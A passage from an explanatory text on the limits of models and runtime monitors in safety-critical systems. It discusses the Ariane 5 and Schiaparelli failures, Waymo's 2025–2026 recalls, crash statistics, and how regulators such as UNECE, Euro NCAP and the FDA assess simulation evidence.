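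Engineers therefore have to choose a limit, and that choice is another claim about the world. A car that allowed for ice on every road would have to leave 200 m to stop from 20 m/s, even on a dry summer day. It would be more practical for the car to test its brakes gently while the road ahead is clear, or to slow down when the temperature approaches freezing. Both measures give earlier warning, but neither guarantees that the next bend will have as much grip as the last one.

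The fallback also depends on a model, because the theorem about recovering from a departure assumes that the machine follows its model again once the fallback takes over. That assumption fails on ice, where the fallback uses the same brakes whose failure set off the alarm. A Crazyflie that backed away from the wall after an alarm would have a similar problem if it relied on the same faulty distance estimate.

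ModelPlex builds on an older design called Simplex, in which a simple verified controller stands by to take over from an unverified one. This fallback can need fewer assumptions than the controller it replaces. A drone that lands where it is doesn't need to know its distance from the wall, though it does need working motors and a safe place to land. Engineers still have to check the remaining assumptions, but they are easier to test.

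### What a monitor inherits from its model

Krentsel and colleagues, discussing software generally, also object that monitors derived from the same documents as the system may have the same omissions. They recommend that the system's operators review the monitors and add independent measurements, and that every alert trigger a response chosen in advance, such as switching to a fallback.

The objection is only partly true of ModelPlex. Its monitor needs no list of hazards, because it compares the measured motion with the motion the model permits. Ice, worn pads and an overloaded trailer can all make the car slow too little, and the monitor would detect the effect even if nobody had thought of the cause. Frequent alarms are also a sign to engineers that the model needs revising, for instance by widening its limits to fit the new data.

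But the monitor can detect only problems that affect the variables in the model. The car's model has one obstacle, a distance d and a speed v. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the perception network doesn't detect them, the readings of d and v can fit the model until the car hits the pedestrian. A second sensor that looks for anything solid in the car's path, whether or not the network has recognised it, might raise the alarm in time. Someone has to recognise the need for that sensor independently, because a proof about the original model won't reveal it.

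## What recalls and accident investigations show

After a failure in service, investigators can sometimes find what a model was missing by tracing the recorded data back to the wrong assumption. Official inquiries into two space missions did this for models engineers wrote by hand. For cars with learned components, the fullest public record concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, but it explains much less about causes.

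### Ariane 5 and its predecessor's velocity range

The European rocket Ariane 5 reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, with almost the same software. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. The developers knew that seven such conversions could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

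Ariane 4's flights supported this reasoning, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the supplier never tested the unit on that trajectory. Simulations of the complete rocket didn't test the unit either, because they replaced it with a program that imitated its output.

On 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after the first Ariane 5 lifted off, a number in the backup navigation unit grew too large for its software to handle, and the unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software and failed less than a tenth of a second later, sending out diagnostic data. The main computer treated these as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. The calculation that overflowed came from Ariane 4 and served no purpose in flight. Ariane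 4's engineers had let it keep running after lift-off so that they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped at the last moment.

The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, recommended stopping the calculation at lift-off, testing with as much real equipment as possible, and searching the flight software for hidden assumptions about the size of its inputs. When engineers reran the unit's software with the trajectory of the lost flight, it failed in the same way.

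The velocity range was an avoidable model gap, because Ariane 5's designers already knew its trajectory, whereas nobody at Thule had thought of the moon. A requirement gap made the error fatal. The specification required a unit to shut down after an error of this kind, which makes sense for a random hardware fault, when the backup is probably healthy, but not for a software error that both units share. Proof alone would not have helped, because a proof that the conversion never overflows has to assume a velocity range. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's range would have been correct but would not have covered Ariane 5's flight.

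### Schiaparelli and the saturated sensor

Engineers expected Schiaparelli, a Mars lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), to swing only moderately when its parachute opened. They based this on parachute simulations that made too little allowance for uncertainty. They also believed that if the lander turned faster than its motion sensor could measure, the sensor's saturation warning would last 15 milliseconds. That belief had even weaker support, since nobody had recorded the figure when accepting the sensor from its supplier.

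On 19 October 2016 the lander swung much harder than predicted, and the warning stayed on for about a second. During that time the software assumed the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. Its estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

The lander's radar measured the distance r to the ground, and the software used the estimated tilt θ to turn this into a height. In simplified form,

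height = r · cos θ.

The cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 km would become a height of about −3.9 km. The software behaved as though the Schiaparelli lander had already landed. It released the parachute early and switched off the thrusters after three seconds instead of about thirty. The lander fell the remaining 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

ESA's inquiry, which reported in 2017, recommended better modelling of parachutes and sensor saturation, along with simple checks on the results, such as rejecting a negative altitude. The parachute and sensor problems were model gaps. The missing check was a requirement gap, and perhaps the easiest of the three to close, because a descending lander can't be underground, however wrong the parachute simulation is. The lander would still have needed another way to estimate its height after rejecting the bad value.

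### Waymo's freeway recalls

In a US recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and explains how it will fix the defect, so the recall reports that NHTSA publishes are the company's own account. Waymo owns its cars and usually fixes them with a software update.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events counted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software, 5–17 November 2025 |
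| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Software and operating changes, 16–29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries | None yet; freeway driving suspended |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | At least one collision | Software, completed 6 November 2026 |

Press figures for the November recalls differ. The Machine Record, an incident register, notes a report of 3,871 vehicles, which is the number in the June filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall documents give a figure of 4,488, which includes cars with Waymo's newer sixth-generation system.

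To drive safely on freeways, Waymo's cars had to recognise closures from signs and cones, and stay out. The June filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), does not describe the tests that had convinced Waymo the cars would do this. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

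Waymo designed the June software to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be in one. It also changed its procedures so staff could identify planned closures earlier and give a car more remote help. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The filing gives dates for the software update and the return to freeways, but describes no test of the new software.

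Rivers reports that Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record, it did so because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo stopped its freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the new recall on 20 November. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

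It is tempting to call all of this a model gap, since roadworks are a familiar example of an open world. The public record doesn't support that. In June, Waymo put the Bay Area entries down to the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Those causes belong in different categories:

- If the cars failed to recognise a layout that Waymo's simulations and test data didn't contain, there was a model gap.
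- If the test data did contain similar layouts but Waymo never ran the cases that would have exposed the failure, there was an evaluation gap.
- If the cars recognised the zone and the written rules ranked another hazard above it, there was a requirement gap. If the rules had the right ranking and the program didn't follow it, there was an ordinary software fault.

The filing doesn't sort the seven cars by cause. The six Phoenix entries look more like recognition failures, because Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the closure signs, but that doesn't show what the tests included.

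We also cannot tell whether the June fix failed in the autumn or a different problem appeared. Waymo attributed the November recall to "unusual circumstances", which could mean closures unlike those in its June tests or the same weakness recurring in a less common form.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, in which a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. This failure is easier to classify because the car detected the hazard and then responded badly. More realistic images of floods would probably not have fixed it.

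### Officers who disappear from view

The other November recall concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic. A car has to follow an officer's command until the officer changes it, even if something blocks the car's view of the officer. Claims Journal reports that Waymo filed the recall after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily hidden. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

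A crash in Austin the previous May shows the difficulty, though it may not be the one that led to the recall. According to Waymo's report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), police officers were directing traffic at a junction. The Waymo car stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in. An officer had just waved another car through, and the two collided. Waymo recorded a speed of 8 mph and no injuries.

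It also recorded that the car was within its operational design domain. The company's declared conditions evidently allowed for this junction, so it can't blame the crash on conditions it had excluded. If its simulations never included an officer who disappears behind a passing lorry, the tests had a model gap. Otherwise, the fault lay in the program or in too few tests.

### The school-bus fix

The school-bus recall has the clearest cause, because the problem began with one software release. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had not caused the problem before the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking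 the bus, and the car could drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

The priority feature's earlier record was evidence only about how the feature behaved with the old predictions. Waymo's software had changed, although the buses on its streets had not. Ariane 5's engineers had relied on an old record in much the same way, but they were using almost the same software on a different flight path.

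In the first known event, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring found the event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about another Waymo car that had driven around the front of a stopped bus close to children getting off. Waymo's engineers traced the cause that month. By 17 November the company had installed a fix on every affected car, so that the cars would no longer prioritize avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a school bus.

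Waymo's recall report describes the testing of its fix only as "successful validation". NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked for every relevant test, simulation and analysis, with the measures and pass criteria Waymo had used. An outsider would need these details to judge whether the simulated buses behaved like real ones.

According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district had already recorded 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars, five of them after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

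On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, a formal review of whether the software fix for their behaviour around school buses was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, though the agency keeps the total confidential. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

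The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even though a majority came after it, because the two periods have different lengths. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and nearly 51 weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query. If there were ten incidents a week before the fix and two a week afterwards, the rate would have fallen by 80%, yet there would be about 90 incidents before and 100 after. Even if all the later incidents happened in the 15 weeks to the beginning of March, the rate could have fallen by a third with a majority still coming after the fix. A growing fleet would make the comparison harder still. The count does show that the fix didn't end the violations, and passing a stopped school bus is illegal even if it happens only occasionally.

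The August change looks like an ordinary software fault, in which a new component interfered with an old one. There may also have been a requirement gap, if no written rule gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way. If the simulated buses in Waymo's tests never stood still long enough for the software to register that the car might be blocking them, there was a model gap as well. The later incidents may have different causes, which NHTSA is supposed to determine through its query.

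### What the crash rates add

Waymo's overall crash record looks very good. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the company reports 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Rivers gives a newer company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

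These are the company's numbers, but others can check parts of them because US manufacturers must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA. In 2025, Waymo researchers also published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They estimated 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of street, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, even over that distance.

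The closest thing to an outside audit is a 2024 study in which the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with a baseline from its own data on human drivers. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with an expected 26, and nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78. If the baseline is treated as exact, the injury figures are consistent with a true reduction of about 72% to 99%. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it isn't fully independent, although the baseline was Swiss Re's. For a 2025 article, the journalist Timothy B. Lee read Waymo's own reports of its more serious crashes and judged that other road users had caused most of them.

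The reductions are so large that they probably don't come entirely from comparisons that favor the cars. But both studies cover driving on ordinary streets before the freeway events of 2026, so they can't show how safe the cars are beside a closed lane at 65 mph. Deaths are even rarer, and by the earlier calculation for rare events, it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that the cars reduce them.

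The crash rates also leave out most of the behaviour that led to the recalls. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the company's record but no crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour up to its recall, or from the closed-lane events in November. A fleet could halve its crash rate in a year when it passed more stopped school buses than ever. Waymo's cars can crash much less than human drivers and still have a dangerous weakness near roadworks.

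### Why cases can't be turned into a rate

Accident investigations can show how model gaps cause harm, but not what share of models have them, because investigators start with systems that failed. Ariane 4 may have carried other wrong assumptions that never caused a failure, and some Mars probes may have landed safely despite parachute models as poor as Schiaparelli's.

Recalls also depend on who is monitoring the cars. Waymo's monitoring found the first school-bus event, a school district kept its own count, and a media report led to NHTSA's first investigation. An illegal manoeuvre on an empty street at night may leave no record outside the company. So a manufacturer that monitors its cars closely may report more defects than one that doesn't. This is one reason for the UN rules on in-service monitoring, described in the next section.

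The events are not independent either. The 13 freeway events in the June filing happened on only three dates, with seven on 18 May. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, and several may meet the same badly placed cones within an hour. Human drivers also make the same mistake at the same roadworks, but they don't all share one set of weaknesses. Treating the seven events on 18 May as independent failures would make the estimated rate look more precise than it is, but counting them as one would hide how many cars a single unusual closure can affect.

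Calculating a failure rate requires counting the occasions when nothing went wrong as well as the failures. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for the number of times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. Twelve violations would be a rate of about one in 830 if there were 10,000 encounters, and about one in 83,000 if there were a million. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's.

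## What regulators require of simulation evidence

When a manufacturer offers simulated tests as evidence that a car is safe, the regulator needs to know how closely the simulator matches the car. In countries with type approval, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is good enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) contains a basic version of this rule. A manufacturer that wants to use a mathematical model in place of a physical test must first run a physical test and prove that the two sets of results are comparable, though the clause gives no figure for "comparable". The approval authority receives a validation report, and it can require a new validation if a later change to the model or its software is likely to invalidate the report.

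This is workable when a model replaces one fixed test. But a simulator for an automated car has to stand in for public roads, so it needs a broader check.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's type approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

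Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The global technical regulation has no direct legal force. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start adopting all or part of it into national law, or explain in writing why it can't.

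Both texts require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for managing safety throughout the product's life. They also require credible test tools, a combination of virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after release.

### Which requirements address the model gap

The credibility requirement addresses it most directly. Two earlier sets of rules already treated the simulator as something to assess: the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, and United Nations Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance. They look at five properties of a virtual toolchain, which is the simulator together with its models and supporting software:

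- capability, or what the toolchain can simulate and what risks come with relying on it;
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces measurements;
- correctness, or whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- usability, or what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose, or whether it suits the conditions in which the car will drive.

Accuracy and fitness for purpose concern how well the model matches the world. Verifying that a simulator is correct does not establish either, because it can correctly solve the wrong equations.

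Combining three kinds of test can cover more situations without showing whether the simulator matches reality. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph of Regulation No. 185 under which assessors check that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" is enough to support the safety case. Coverage means how fully the tests represent the situations a car will meet. Suppose a manufacturer tests rain only in the simulator and darkness only on a track. The combined coverage includes both, but nobody has compared simulated rain with real rain. To measure the model gap, engineers have to run the same test in the simulator and on the track, as in the paired experiments described earlier.

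Coverage mainly addresses the evaluation gap. Road tests may reveal a situation missing from the manufacturer's list, but only if it occurs during the tests. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, claims that miles driven are "not evidence" under the regulation, but the paragraphs it quotes include road tests as one of the three kinds of evidence.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulation No. 185 requires it to explain how the manufacturer chose its test scenarios and which metrics and targets it used. The written explanation lets an assessor dispute the manufacturer's reasoning, including the claim that simulated results carry over to the road, but it doesn't make the simulator more accurate.

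Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would let them do so virtually, within the toolchain's capabilities. Repeating a braking test in the manufacturer's own simulator can reveal a reporting error or a badly chosen test, but finding an error in the simulated brakes would require a track test.

Monitoring after release can reveal model gaps that all earlier tests missed, such as an unusual layout of cones. Manufacturers will have to report certain occurrences, and the draft guidance includes thresholds for what counts as critical. To measure a simulator's error from these reports, someone has to recreate each incident in the simulator and check whether the simulated car makes the same mistake.

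Waiting for crashes is slow, so regulators are also interested in warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission paper from October 2026 that tested two such measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The measure of distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The recordings come from an American study of human drivers, so automated cars may need different warning signs. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of cars in use as still conceptual.

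### A numerical limit for braking

Regulation No. 185 appears to set no general limit on how far simulated results may differ from physical ones. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the new rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on management systems, safety cases and monitoring. In May, a workshop on using virtual tests more widely in vehicle regulation drew largely on the same rules. The participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

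Numerical limits do exist for narrower tests. Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, lets manufacturers predict some of their own results by simulation. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) sets these limits for a car approaching another vehicle or a cyclist from behind:

| Quantity | Largest accepted difference between simulation and track |
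|---|---|
| Time to collision when emergency braking starts | 0.2 s |
| Time to collision when the warning starts | 0.2 s |
| Distance left after stopping | 1.0 m |
| Impact speed | 1.0 m/s |

The simulated and measured deceleration curves must also score at least 0.5 for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is lenient, since the ISO standard that defines the score rates anything up to 0.58 as poor. Euro NCAP picks random cases to check on a track, and at least 75% of those must meet the limits. If it checked four cases, a simulator that met the limits in only 60% of cases would have a 48% chance of passing. The limits were provisional when Euro NCAP published them.

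The protocol also lets manufacturers assume that the simulated car detects every object within its sensors' field of view. The limits therefore test how well the simulator predicts braking once the car has detected an object, but not the simulated camera images, which were the larger source of error in the small-car experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues.

### Assessing a simulator for one braking scenario

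An invented example shows what a credibility assessment involves. An automated car has to stop at least 0.5 m short of a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer wants to simulate 2,000 combinations of speed, load and road surface and test only a few on a track.

The engineers begin with the intended use, which is to predict the clearance (the distance left between the two vehicles). The simulated car receives the other vehicle's position as an input, so the results aren't evidence that the real cameras would detect that vehicle.

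Next they state the range of validity: speeds from 20 to 60 km/h, level asphalt, dry or wet, any load up to the legal maximum, and brakes between 10 and 300 °C. Ice, steep hills and trailers are outside this range.

Then they compare the simulator with measurements that they did not use to tune it:

| Speed and surface | Simulated clearance (m) | Measured clearance (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
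| 20 km/h, dry | 2.6 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| 20 km/h, wet | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| 40 km/h, dry | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| 40 km/h, wet | 2.3 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| 60 km/h, dry | 2.4 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| 60 km/h, wet | 2.1 | 1.3 | −0.8 |

All six differences are within Euro NCAP's limit of 1.0 m, but in every test the real car stopped closer to the obstacle than the simulator predicted. If errors in both directions were equally likely, all six would fall on the same side only about 3% of the time. The simulator probably overestimates grip, especially on wet roads. A simulator with this bias can pass a limit that applies equally to errors in both directions. The engineers could correct the tyre model, but they would then need new tests to validate it, so they keep the model and allow for its error.

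To find out how large the error might be elsewhere, they run 19 more track tests on combinations drawn at random from the 2,000. The worst clearance is 0.9 m shorter than predicted. By the argument used earlier for reachable sets, the chance that another random combination has a larger shortfall is at most 1 in 20. The instruments may be wrong by 0.1 m, so a simulated run counts as a pass only if its clearance is at least

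0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.5 m.

A 5% chance of a larger shortfall still allows an average of up to 100 of the 2,000 combinations to have one. The first six tests suggest that most of these would involve high speeds on wet roads, so the engineers should run extra track tests in those conditions.

Finally, somebody has to sign the report, which names the versions of the simulator and the braking software, the tests, the range of validity and the 1.5 m limit. An assessor picks a few more cases and has the manufacturer run them on a track. If the manufacturer later changes the brake pads, the report no longer supports the car's approval unless somebody shows that the change makes no difference. The assessor also has to decide whether 5% is low enough. Reducing it to 1% would take 99 random tests instead of 19.

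### Recording where a model holds

The range of validity is useful only if it stays with the model when somebody reuses it. A validity frame records the conditions under which a model has been shown to match reality and the procedures for checking it again. *Validity Frame Concept as Effort-Cutting Technique within the Verification and Validation* (Van Acker, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to the "experimental frames" of the early 1980s and divides a frame into three parts. The first describes the model's inputs and outputs with their limits, the software and hardware that run the model, and how accurate it has proved to be. The second gives the intended scope and context of use. The third contains the procedures for running experiments, calibrating the model and assessing its validity.

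The simplest example is an electrical resistor. Ohm's law predicts its behaviour well enough within certain ranges of temperature and voltage. If the frame includes those ranges, design software can detect when an engineer has used the law outside them and request a more detailed model. A larger example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The controller predicts the car's braking distance from a model of the car and the heat in its brakes, so a frame would specify the conditions under which engineers can trust that prediction.

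The frame also records details such as the numerical solver, its step size and the compiler. For the braking simulator above, changing the step size could invalidate the comparison even if the tyre model stays the same.

A frame that attached Ariane 4's velocity range to the reused navigation software could have warned Ariane 5's engineers, but a frame would not have helped at Thule. Listing a separate range for each quantity can also mislead. In the braking example, engineers could have written down the same ranges after testing 60 km/h only on dry roads and wet roads only at 20 km/h, without trying the worst combination, 60 km/h on a wet road.

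### More evidence where mistakes cost more

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit way of deciding how much evidence a model needs. Its 2023 guidance on simulations of medical devices builds on a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The manufacturer states the question the model will help answer, then rates the model's risk by how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and by how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence has to be.

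Suppose engineers simulate the stresses in a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. If they use the simulation to choose which size to test to destruction, they can still catch a modelling error in the physical test before it harms a patient. If the simulation replaces the physical test, the possible harm is the same but the decision depends far more on the model, so the manufacturer needs closer agreement between the model and measurements, over more conditions. In the braking example, 19 random tests might be enough for a simulator that only helps engineers choose track tests, but too few for one that replaces track tests.

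The FDA's guidance doesn't set one accuracy figure for all models, so the agency's reviewers have to use judgement. It covers models based on physics or known mechanisms but excludes purely data-driven ones, such as neural networks, so it doesn't settle how to assess a simulator that has learned to generate images or traffic from recordings.

### Flexible criteria and their critics

The main argument for flexible criteria is that the right tolerance depends on the use. A 1 m error in predicted clearance hardly matters if the simulated car stops 5 m short of an obstacle, but if it stops only 0.5 m short, the real car could crash. A fixed limit may also encourage manufacturers to tune a simulator to the official tests. In comments to NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft's emphasis on performance over prescriptive rules.

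Acceptance depends on how the assessor interprets the regulation's central terms, such as "reasonable coverage", so two authorities could reach opposite decisions from the same 19 braking tests. Countries under the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient authority.

Some working documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs suggest that this risk is real. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The guidance meant to make decisions more uniform is due for adoption in March 2027, when the regulation could already be in force. A European Commission proposal for that guidance dropped a reference to statistical methods for choosing how many tests to run of a car's fallback response. The draft also says that test laboratories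 don't need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for their competence.

As a compromise, manufacturers could choose their own numerical limit for each use of a simulator, but they would have to declare and justify it before seeing the results. Assessors would still have to judge whether the limit was strict enough, but manufacturers could no longer loosen it after a disappointing result.

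In 2025, the National Academies concluded that safety-critical systems with learned components need new standards, regulations and test methods, and that existing government guidance on AI is not enough. They also called for general AI standards and industry-specific safety standards to be compatible. Existing rules on software updates, for example, will have to cover retrained models and changes in a model's operating environment.

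The committee also wanted manufacturers to demonstrate safety before wide use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. Regulation No. 185 moves in that direction. The National Academies note that in the United States, NHTSA usually gets involved near the end of a car's development, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes part early in an aircraft's. NHTSA is now updating its guidance on automated driving, including sections on safety cases and roadworks, but the guidance is voluntary and the agency is taking comments until July 2027.

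Learned components may also make parts of the UN rules hard to follow. If a car crashes during testing for approval, the draft guidance requires the manufacturer to find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, to show that it has dealt with the problem. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network turns camera images into driving decisions. Japan warned in October 2026 that engineers may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or trace the cause of an accident, and proposed considering specific requirements for such systems. The UN working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.
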